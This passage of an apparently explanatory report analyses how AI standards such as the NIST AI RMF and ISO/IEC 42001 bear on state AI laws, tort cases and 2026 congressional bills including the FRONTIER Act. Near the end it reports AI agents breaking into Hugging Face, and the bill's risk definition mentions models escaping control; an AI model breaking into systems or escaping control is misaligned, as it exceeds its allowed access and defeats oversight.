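### Which frameworks count, and which edition?

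Colorado's original act and the Texas act both accept any framework that is "nationally or internationally recognized", but neither defines the phrase. ISO/IEC 42001 clearly qualifies, but a checklist that an industry group published last year might not, even if many companies use it.

Under Colorado's 2024 act, the attorney general could have settled some of these questions in advance by designating frameworks and writing rules on how to recognise others. The Texas act has no such procedure, so a company that picks an unusual framework will find out whether the framework qualifies only if the attorney general sues and a judge decides. New York's S 1169, a bill on automated decisions, would let the attorney general name acceptable alternatives to the AI RMF, but Fryc found that most bills of this kind do not specify who decides which alternatives qualify.

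Colorado also required an alternative framework to be at least "substantially equivalent" to the act's own requirements. The comparison is awkward because the act required companies to notify consumers and let them appeal decisions, which a general risk management framework might cover only briefly. If a court had insisted on equivalence for every requirement, few frameworks would have qualified. The Texas act doesn't have this condition, so a weak framework could qualify if it was well enough known.

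Both laws use dynamic references to NIST's documents, the "latest version" in Colorado and the "most recent version" in Texas, so federal officials can change what a state law protects by revising those documents. If Colorado had kept its act and NIST had then removed the AI RMF's references to diversity, as the White House wants, a federal decision would have changed the conditions for a defence under a state anti-discrimination law.

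Neither law gives companies time to adapt to a new edition, whereas Ohio's cybersecurity law allows a year. The Texas act does not make clear whether a company would have to comply with the old text or the new one if NIST published a new profile the day before the company discovered a violation. The argument for the old text is that no company can reorganise a risk programme in a day, but the words "most recent version" favour the new one.

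### What it means to comply with the AI RMF

Because the AI RMF has no pass mark, a court applying Colorado's defence would have had to invent a test.

The strictest test of compliance would require a company to achieve all 72 outcomes in the framework, which NIST does not expect. A looser test would require the company only to choose the outcomes relevant to its product, record its reasons and do what it planned. This fits NIST's advice better, but it lets the company choose most of the conditions for its own defence. A company could also argue that it complied merely by having people responsible for each of the four functions, and the defence would then require very little.

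The word "otherwise" in Colorado's defence suggests that the court should set the violation aside and examine the rest of the company's programme. A company that has discriminated has presumably failed to manage a risk, and without that word the attorney general could argue that this failure alone proves the company was not complying with the AI RMF.

Because Texas requires only substantial compliance, a company there can have some gaps in its programme. But a judge still has to decide which gaps are serious enough to defeat the defence. In both states, a company would be wise to keep dated records of what it chose to do and why.

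### One hiring tool in three states

Suppose a company with revenue above $500m trains a frontier model, builds a hiring tool on it and uses the tool to screen applicants for its own jobs. This makes the company both a developer and a deployer. Suppose also that the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women.

Only the attorney general could sue under Colorado's 2024 act. The state would have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk of discrimination or neglected a specific duty, such as the impact assessment. It would not have to prove that the company meant to discriminate. A company that had never compared an AI tool's results for men and women would have difficulty showing that its assessment was adequate.

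If the company's own review had found the gap, it would have had to report the discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. It could then have used the affirmative defence by proving that it had cured the violation and otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

A woman the tool had rejected could sue under existing discrimination law. The company could not use the act's presumption or defence against her, because both applied "only to an enforcement action brought by the attorney general".

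In *Texas*, again only the attorney general could sue, and the state would have to prove that the company intended to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact, such as the gap between 10% and 30%, "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. Without other evidence, the company would not need a defence. If an internal message showed that managers wanted to hire fewer women, the attorney general would have a case, but the company could still escape a penalty if it had discovered the violation in one of the four ways.

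The rejected woman could still sue under existing employment law, because the Texas defence covers only the state's action for penalties. It is somewhat unclear how she could use the AI act itself, which "does not provide a basis for" a private lawsuit over a violation of the act "or any other law". A company might argue that this prevents her from using a breach of the act to help prove another claim. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar sentence, but it also stated that it did not affect other rights and claims, which the Texas act does not.

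California's SB 53 would not cover the failure, because a biased hiring tool is not a catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek a penalty only if the company had committed a separate violation, such as not publishing its framework or breaking a promise in it about dangerous capabilities. The woman could sue under California's discrimination law, and the company's disclosures under SB 53 would not protect the company.

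None of the three laws would stop the woman's lawsuit. Assuming that the developer did not intend to harm him, they also would not help or hinder the man whose liver was damaged by a chatbot's advice on painkillers, because his injury did not result from discrimination and is far too small to count as a catastrophe. So far, the states that offer companies protection for following a framework have protected them only from enforcement by the state, although Fryc concludes that voluntary frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements".

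### Bills that would have protected companies from private lawsuits

In 2026, legislators in Illinois (SB 3502 and SB 3590), Maryland (HB 712) and Vermont (H 792) proposed to go further. According to Fryc, their bills would have given AI companies a safe harbour from product liability lawsuits.

To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices". It would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet describing the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks, red-teaming results and what the developer had done about them. A deployer would need only a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards.

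These bills could have changed the outcome of the painkiller case. If most developers tested medical chatbots with single questions and no follow-ups, a developer that did the same could argue that it had followed industry best practice, and the man might lose his product liability claim.

The data sheet is the best safeguard in these bills, because officials would receive the red-teaming results. If a chatbot approved half of all prohibited doses, the attorney general would at least know that rate. But the conditions Fryc lists do not include a maximum failure rate. A developer would have to report its results and its attempts to improve them, and could apparently qualify even if the chatbot was still dangerous.

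Under Washington's HB 2157, a bill on automated decisions, a developer or deployer that followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 would have been presumed to comply with the bill. The bill would also have created a rebuttable presumption for deployers whose risk management conformed to one of these documents or to something similarly rigorous.

The presumption in Washington's bill resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but NIST and ISO did not write their documents to explain the bill. Washington's presumption could also have covered companies that had applied only a few parts of the AI RMF.

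None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The legislatures of Maryland, Vermont and Washington finished their regular sessions in the first half of the year, so supporters there will have to introduce new bills in 2027. The Illinois bills could still pass before the current General Assembly's term ends in January.

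## Standards in court: established tort law and the AI lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

The state laws that name AI standards have little effect on private lawsuits, so someone who sues an AI company over an injury in the United States relies mostly on ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Judges developed tort law's rules on standards long before AI, in cases about boats, scaffolds, medicines and cars.

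### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts from Arlington had warned of strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the crews' own sets were out of order.

Only one company on that coast routinely supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done no worse than most of its competitors. A federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In a passage lawyers still quote, Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent but is never the measure of prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (reproduced in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*). An adequate radio cost little, was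 fairly reliable and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

Hand found "no custom at all as to receiving sets", because only some tugs had them, so he did not have to overrule an industry's custom. Since some owners thought the device necessary, the court could say that they were right "and the others too slack".

Developers of medical chatbots may be in a similar position. If some test whole conversations and others test only single questions, a court has no settled custom to follow or reject. The man whose liver was damaged by a chatbot's advice could argue that the more careful developers were right, particularly if the follow-up test was cheap. The developer could still tell the jury what its competitors did, since custom remains evidence of what is practical.

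Courts defer much more to custom in medical malpractice cases, where the usual practice of competent doctors normally sets the standard of care. They probably won't defer as much to AI companies. As Hurwitz and Lu point out, AI engineers, unlike doctors, don't belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its members. Custom also gets much of its authority from long experience, which a new industry lacks.

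### When breaking a rule proves carelessness

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a standard carries more weight in court once a statute or regulation requires it. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights a statute required was negligence in itself.

The same court also set limits. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939) it excused two people who had walked along the wrong side of a highway, because traffic was much heavier on the side they should have used. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. Practising without a licence was illegal, but the court held that this alone did not prove he had treated her carelessly.

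*Brown* could matter a lot for AI laws because several of them mainly require documents. A developer that fails to publish its safety framework breaks California's SB 53, but a missing document rarely injures anyone directly. A claimant would have to show how it led to the injury. A law that required a specific dosing test would be much closer to the law that required lights on the buggy.

Vague duties help claimants less than specific ones. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts often treat the violation of a general requirement, such as the duty to keep a workplace safe, only as evidence of carelessness. Presidential orders on AI help claimants even less, since they often state that they create no rights for private parties.

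### Product defects and the Pennsylvania exception

In product liability cases, many courts consult the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, called Restatements. Under Section 4 of its 1998 Restatement on product liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury may consider this but can still find a defect.

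The section covers only statutes and regulations. The AI RMF is neither, so a chatbot whose developer ignored it would not automatically be defective. In most states, either side could still offer a voluntary standard as evidence.

Pennsylvania courts keep much of the evidence that a product complied with standards from the jury. Michael Sullivan was seriously hurt when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed under him. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and he argued that the design was defective because a user could turn them by accident. The manufacturer, Werner, wanted an expert to testify that the scaffold met OSHA's rules and a private standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

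The trial judge refused. When the jurors asked to inspect a sample scaffold, the defence lawyers first covered its OSHA and ANSI stickers. The jurors also asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. They awarded Sullivan $2.5m.

The state's supreme court upheld the result in December 2023. The lead opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023) relies on the principle that a seller is strictly liable for a defective product even after taking "all possible care". Mundy reasons that evidence of compliance concerns the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion, and that it distracts the jury from the product. A manufacturer can presumably still present evidence of the features that make its product compliant.

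Under this rule, the developer of the painkiller chatbot could not defend its design by telling the jury that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it could show that the chatbot checked every request against the single-dose limit. The court's reasoning is quite persuasive for this kind of certificate, which provides little information about the chatbot.

Hurwitz and Lu present the exclusion as the court's holding, but only three of the six justices joined the lead opinion. Two dissented. The sixth agreed with the result but thought the record was inadequate to settle the legal question, according to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*. A lower appeals court's 2021 ruling in the same case, which also excluded the evidence, still stands. As the law firm's title indicates, few other states exclude such evidence. Werner told the court that at least 45 states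 admit it.

### When federal law blocks a state claim

Courts want a clear sign that Congress or a regulator intended to displace a state claim before they block it. Hurwitz and Lu stress that detailed regulation is not enough by itself. Four Supreme Court cases show that the outcome depends heavily on the particular statute and what the agency decided.

| Case | Federal decision | Could the state claim go ahead? | Main reason |
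|---|---|---|---|
| *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | Regulators let carmakers choose among several restraint systems | No | A claim that the car needed an airbag would have taken away that choice |
| *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) | The Coast Guard decided not to require propeller guards on boats | Yes | Deciding against a federal rule did not stop states from demanding more care |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a heart catheter after a full safety review | No | Congress had barred states from adding requirements for such devices |
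| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | The FDA approved a drug's warning label | Yes | Congress had not barred these claims, and the company could have strengthened the warning |

Most AI systems are in a position similar to the one in *Sprietsma*. Congress made the AI RMF voluntary, so the framework imposes no federal requirement that a state court could contradict.

Medical chatbots could be different. If the FDA had approved the painkiller chatbot after the kind of review in *Riegel*, the man's claim might fail even if he could prove the fault. But most medical devices reach the US market through a quicker clearance process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let claims over a device cleared this way go ahead.

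If Congress ever creates an AI regulator, and the agency deliberately lets developers choose between several safety methods, *Geier* might prevent juries from holding a developer liable for not choosing a particular one.

### What 107 cases show

To find out how judges handle standards in practice, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies alongside terms for product claims. They then read the results and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. They sorted the cases along seven lines, which amount to questions that a judge might ask:

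- *What kind of claim is it?* Industry standards matter little if the claimant alleges a manufacturing defect, because the jury compares the item with the maker's own design. They matter more in a dispute over the design itself.
- *What does a party want the standard to prove?* It may be that a danger was well known, that a safer design was possible or that an advertisement was false. In one case, a court allowed testimony that a company had promoted its compliance with ASTM standards without testing for it.
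- *Who wrote it?* ISO's process helped persuade one court that its standards were trustworthy. In another case, there was evidence that an ANSI committee might not represent a broad cross-section of interests.
- *Whom does it address?* Some judges exclude OSHA's rules from suits against manufacturers because the rules bind employers.
- *When did it come out?* Mississippi's supreme court held that an IEEE standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974.
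- *How does the expert use it?* A judge may exclude an expert who names a standard but never applies it to the facts.
- *Does a law give it extra force?* Texas presumes that a carmaker is not liable if the car met the relevant federal standards, but claimants can overturn this by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public.

A standard's date will often matter in AI cases because models and tests change quickly. Suppose the man followed the chatbot's advice in 2025 and NIST first recommended follow-up questions in 2026. He could hardly use that recommendation to prove what developers knew in 2025, but he might use it to show that the test had been feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert rely on a later ANSI standard for a similar purpose.

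In most of the decisions the article describes, judges treated the standard as evidence and left the jury to weigh it. The judge in one 2022 case admitted ISO standards as "one of the factors" but would not tell jurors that violating them was negligence in itself. The strongest protection came from legislatures. Michigan once shielded the makers of FDA-approved drugs almost completely, under a law it has since repealed. The article concludes from these cases that compliance is almost never conclusive and noncompliance is rarely enough by itself.

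The conclusion fits the legal rules, but the survey cannot show how often a standard decides a case. It does not report how many of the 107 decisions went each way, and by its own account the sample is too small for statistical analysis. It also includes only cases in which a judge wrote about standards, so it misses settlements and claims that nobody brought because the company had clearly complied. If compliance often discourages people from suing, it protects companies more than the reported cases suggest.

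The article also discloses that ChatGPT looked for patterns in the authors' case summaries and drafted the two parts that analyse them, which Hurwitz then revised. Hurwitz asked it, "Are you making any of the above information up?" and warned it that at least one citation was wrong. At least one error remains in a footnote, which cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", combining the names of two separate cases that appear elsewhere in the article. The main finding doesn't depend on that citation and agrees with Section 4 of the Restatement, but a lawyer should look up any individual case before using it.

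### Do courts already use the AI RMF?

In a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Fryc writes that courts "are already using" frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. The body of the article claims only that courts *can* use them, citing a 2000 case against a South Carolina school district and a 2012 case against a cruise line, both older than the AI RMF. It also cites a chatbot case, but only to show that claimants are suing under product liability law.

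Hurwitz and Lu write that courts and regulators have adopted few AI standards. They expect the standards to reach juries first through expert witnesses, who need a recognised method to explain what competent developers do. The cited evidence supports this view better than Fryc's summary, although a trial court may have relied on the AI RMF in a ruling that neither article mentions.

Fryc also suggests that following NIST or ISO standards could be "dispositive in most strict liability cases relating to AI". This is hard to reconcile with the Restatement, under which even compliance with a binding regulation does not rule out a defect.

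In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. They start from *The T.J. Hooper*, which shows that reasonable care can require more than common practice. NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for being even-handed, so a court would presumably consider its advice reasonable. In its Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests that organisations have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading developers did not appear to have one, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies may already be breaching their duty of care.

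The weak point in this argument is that reasonable advice does not necessarily create a legal duty. There may be several reasonable ways to manage a risk, and NIST tells organisations to use the parts of its framework that suit them. Hand required radios because they were cheap and would have let the tugs' crews hear a warning in time, not because an agency had recommended them.

A claimant would need similar evidence about a plan to halt deployment. The man with the damaged liver would have to show that such a plan would probably have led the developer to withdraw or fix the chatbot before he used it. The evidence that developers had no such plans also dates from 2024, before California required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

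A company's own policies may create more legal risk for it than NIST's guidance does. In *Negligence & AI*, a commentary from the law firm Hogan Lovells, Och expects courts to define reasonable care by drawing on industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and internal policies. Och warns that claimants may present an ambitious policy as a duty that the company imposed on itself and then failed to meet.

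This tactic has limits. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts treat internal policies as relevant but not decisive. Courts typically want proof that someone relied on a promise, or that it increased the danger, before they recognise it as a separate legal duty. Even so, Och's warning gives companies another reason to promise little in public, but Och advises them to adopt realistic policies and be able to prove that staff follow them.

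### Tesla and the levels of automation

The driver of a 2019 Tesla dropped his phone while the car's Autopilot system was on. As he reached for the phone, the car ran a stop sign at 65 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, notes that the system had detected the stop sign and the parked vehicle.

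In June 2025 a federal judge in Florida sent the Tesla Autopilot case to a jury. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the case raises an old question about how far a company must go to make its product foolproof.

Before the trial, the two sides disputed whether Tesla could use SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. Tesla wanted to show that its system was "level 2", which means that a human driver must supervise it at all times. The claimants objected that this would unfairly prejudice the jury. The judge disagreed and let Tesla use the standard, according to the order that Hurwitz and Lu quote.

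That August the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240m. Tesla then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or change the judgment.

SAE J3016 defines "level 2" but does not specify how safe a level 2 system must be or how well it must keep the driver's attention. A jury could therefore accept Tesla's label and still find that the company should have done more to prevent misuse. Jurors do not publish their reasons, so nobody can tell how much the standard influenced them.

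The SAE levels can also help plaintiffs. In a separate class action, Tesla owners allege that the company misled them about what it called "Full Self-Driving". Hurwitz and Lu explain that the court can use the levels to compare what the advertising implied with what the cars could do. The owners do not have to prove that anyone crashed. A consumer or a state attorney general could similarly use an AI testing standard against a company that advertised a chatbot as meeting it.

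### The Character.AI case

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide. He had formed a close relationship with one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company could have foreseen the harm and failed to design the service to protect children.

In May 2025 the court declined to rule, at that early stage, that everything a chatbot produces is protected speech, and it let her main claims continue. It also treated the app as a product for claims about faults in the app itself. This was an important step for claimants, but the court did not yet have to decide what a careful developer would have tested.

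It may never do so, because in January 2026 news outlets reported that the parties had settled this case and several related ones on undisclosed terms. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements like these to slow the development of the law, even if they lead companies to change their products.

In a later case of this kind, engineering standards may offer little guidance because the danger comes from an emotional relationship that the product encourages. Industry practice may mean what a handful of young companies do. If a company adds safeguards after someone sues, federal evidence rules prevent the claimant from using them to prove that the company was careless earlier. The claimant may still be able to use them to show that the safeguards were feasible, if the company denies that they were.

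### A partial shield and a partial sword

Some legal scholars want courts to give standards a more definite weight, starting with self-driving cars. A manufacturer that complied with recognised safety standards would get some protection from liability, while failure to comply would strengthen the claimant's case without deciding it. Juries would then have a benchmark for judging a very complicated product.

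Several private bodies have written standards for these cars. One of them, UL 4600 from Underwriters Laboratories, requires a written "safety case", in which the manufacturer lists the hazards the car should avoid and uses test results to argue that the car avoids them. Manufacturers' experts helped write the standards, but as of 2025 no manufacturer had publicly committed to following any of them. Supporters of the proposal hope legal protection would change this.

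The shield would matter most for punitive damages, where many courts already treat compliance as a strong defence. Fryc lists cases where that defence failed. In one, a manufacturer had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs to save money. In another, a company knew about a remaining danger but neither warned people nor fixed it.

Limiting the shield to punitive damages would avoid much of the harm that immunity can do. In the earlier example of the two chatbot tests, the threat of ordinary compensation was enough to make the company run both, so protection from punitive damages would not change its choice. But the shield could still do harm where few victims sue, because the company then pays too little in ordinary compensation, and punitive damages are one way to make up the difference.

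Courts would also have to decide which standards count. The main ones for self-driving cars cover different issues, and a company might follow three out of five. A jury would struggle to judge the company's compliance for itself, and as of 2025 nobody certified compliance with any of these standards. The AI RMF would be even harder to use as a defense because it sets no threshold for compliance.

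### Suing the body that wrote the standard

If a standard recommends too little, an injured person may want to sue its authors as well as the company that followed it. American courts have disagreed about whether the authors can be sued.

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. The association had not told blood banks to use indirect tests that would have excluded many infected donors. New Jersey's supreme court upheld a verdict that made the association 30% responsible, largely because the association had considerable control over how blood banks worked.

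In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington state appeals court upheld a verdict against a swimming pool trade association. A teenager had been paralysed after diving from a board into a pool that the association's standards allowed, and the association knew about the danger.

Other courts have rejected such claims. After a warehouse fire in Louisiana, a federal court ruled in 1999 that the National Fire Protection Association owed no duty to the people who lost property, because it did not control whether anyone followed its standards. On that reasoning, ISO would probably be safe from a suit over ISO/IEC 42001, because companies are free to ignore it. A private body would be more exposed to such suits if developers needed its approval to operate.

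Standards bodies also face a risk under competition law. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on a standards committee used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved what they did. In 2004 Congress reduced the damages in such cases for standards bodies that notify the government of their work in advance.

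NIST has much stronger protection because it is part of the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits over federal employees' carelessness, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. Choosing what to recommend in a voluntary framework almost certainly involves such judgement, so the man with the damaged liver could not realistically sue NIST for leaving follow-up questions out of the AI RMF.

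## 2026: proposals in Congress to make evaluation binding, and the White House agreement

NIST cannot make a developer follow its AI guidance, and a court will usually treat that guidance as one piece of evidence among several. In 2026 members of Congress proposed requiring the largest developers to undergo outside evaluation. Several proposals would also let the government block a dangerous model. None had become law by early December, but the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from six companies.

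### The June draft: CAISI as adviser and licensing office

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require developers with more than $500m in revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body that checks whether a developer manages its risks adequately.

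This verifier would judge whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Attorneys general could seek court orders against companies that broke the rules, and fines could reach $1m a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

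The draft had CAISI, NIST's evaluation centre, write voluntary guidelines on AI security and license the verifiers. The guidelines might not have stayed voluntary in practice, because a verifier that needs CAISI's approval has good reason to use CAISI's methods. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the draft, CAISI would also decide how much risk is acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts.

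CAISI would have had up to $100m a year for this, ten times its maximum for 2026, plus licence fees. Its powers would have ended after three years, according to Roll Call.

For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed at AI model development. DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could cover three states' laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. But the draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, so the man who damaged his liver by following a chatbot's advice could still have sued for negligence.

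### The FRONTIER Act: who would have to comply

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a bill, H.R. 9925, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) moved the licensing of verifiers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the rules. The bill does not mention NIST or CAISI. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

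| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a framework, hire a yearly auditor, register |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5bn and spent at least $10bn | Hire a licensed verifier |

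*Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier. The middle tier would include start-ups that spend heavily but sell little, which California's SB 53 exempts from its main duties.

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise these thresholds but not lower them. Yet it would also require the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power. That would be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

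A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon in a way that public sources do not, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The painkiller chatbot would therefore fall outside the bill even if it injured thousands of people one at a time.

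### How a common practice would become a minimum requirement

The Under Secretary would have to take public comments and finish three sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. One would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, another would create the licensing system for verifiers, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties.

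Each framework would have to include information on how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". By itself, this is not much stronger than SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach to outside standards. But the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would have to address every item on the bill's list, including this one.

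Suppose CAISI recommends a method for testing how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and four of the five largest developers adopt it. The fifth uses a quicker test, as it is free to do today. Under H.R. 9925 it could lose that freedom in stages:

1. The method now looks widely accepted, so the Under Secretary's rules require frameworks to include it or something equally good.
2. The fifth developer writes the method into its framework, and the bill obliges it to comply with what it has published.
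3. An outside auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied, and reports any material departures.
4. If the developer skipped the test, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can seek up to $1m for each day of the violation.

The bill doesn't define "widely accepted". When only a few companies train such models, they could all share a practice that is too weak, which is the problem Judge Hand identified in the tugboat case. The Under Secretary could then set a higher minimum, since the bill doesn't limit the rules to existing practice. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

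The bill also does not expressly require frameworks to conform to the minimum requirements, although according to the sponsors' summary they would have to. Its fines are for violating the section on frameworks, not for violating the rules. A developer that ignored the rules could therefore argue that it owed no fine, but a judge might well disagree.

If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the rules would have been due on January 19, 2027, and the first frameworks in July 2027. The Under Secretary would have had six months to decide what a good framework contains while setting up a new office. By comparison, in 1970 Congress gave the Labor Department two years to adopt workplace standards that already existed.

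### Auditors and verifiers

The yearly auditor would check only whether a company had done what its framework promised, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. It would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses only internally.

To get a licence, a private verifier would have to submit a plan naming its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices change. OSHA's 1971 exposure limits support that view. But verifiers could use different tests, and a developer might hire the one whose tests it expected to pass.

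To limit this danger, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether they are. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This discourages leniency, but it may also lead verifiers to recommend more fixes than necessary, much as doctors order extra tests to protect themselves.

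### Weighing a model's benefits against its risks

The verifier would decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, a simple version of the test is

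*B* > *p* × *L*

In a hypothetical example, a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50bn and has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000bn catastrophe. The expected loss is $10bn, so the model passes. It would pass with any chance of catastrophe below 5%.

Suppose a $1bn safeguard would cut the chance from 1% to 0.2%, preventing $8bn of expected loss. A court that knew these figures would call it careless to leave the safeguard out, but the model passes this version of the bill's test without it. The test compares total benefit with total risk, whereas a court applying negligence law considers whether one more precaution is worth its cost. The bill's test therefore allows a more useful model to carry more risk, even if the people in danger are not the ones who benefit.

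Nobody can measure *p* precisely either. One verifier might estimate 2% and another 8%, and they would reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill also gives no method for valuing lives. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, and those could matter more than the definition.

### What happens to a model that fails

Failing the verifier's test would not in itself break the law. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the problems, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report. The bill sets fines for not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or misrepresenting material facts, but not for having a model that falls short. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

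The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10m a day, and anyone who wilfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

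The bill defines "imminent" broadly to cover any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could arguably act on a risk that exists today even if no disaster is close.

Published testing methods would gain legal weight here too. If the Secretary had published methods relevant to the finding, the Secretary would have to apply them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order. CAISI's methods might count, since CAISI is part of the same department. A developer could then challenge an order by showing that officials had not followed their own methods.

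### Who gets legal protection: SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act

Under H.R. 9925, passing an assessment would not protect a developer from lawsuits, but verifiers would get something close to full immunity. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would need "clear and convincing evidence", which is more than civil courts usually require. A business that lost only property could not sue the verifier at all.

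A verifier that fulfilled its duties under the bill and followed the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Following even a recommendation could therefore help a verifier gain complete protection.

Congress made a similar argument for the SAFETY Act in 2002, that few firms will do the work if one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity also means a careless verifier would not have to compensate victims, so the public would depend on the Under Secretary to revoke its licence.

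An earlier proposal for private verification, California's SB 813 of 2025, would have protected developers instead. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have had the attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have had some legal protection if the certified model later injured someone. The bill did not become law.

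Under a scheme like SB 813, the painkiller developer could have used a certificate to defend itself against a claim by the man with the damaged liver, even if the certifier had never tested follow-up questions.

SB 813 had to offer developers a reward because they could decline to take part. H.R. 9925 would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so Congress has less reason to offer them protection. The Washington Examiner article describes states building voluntary verification markets for everyday risks, such as chatbots that might steer a teenager towards self-harm, and argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional.

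### Tougher proposals in the autumn

H.R. 9925 had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but it was still in committee in September. By then, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models.

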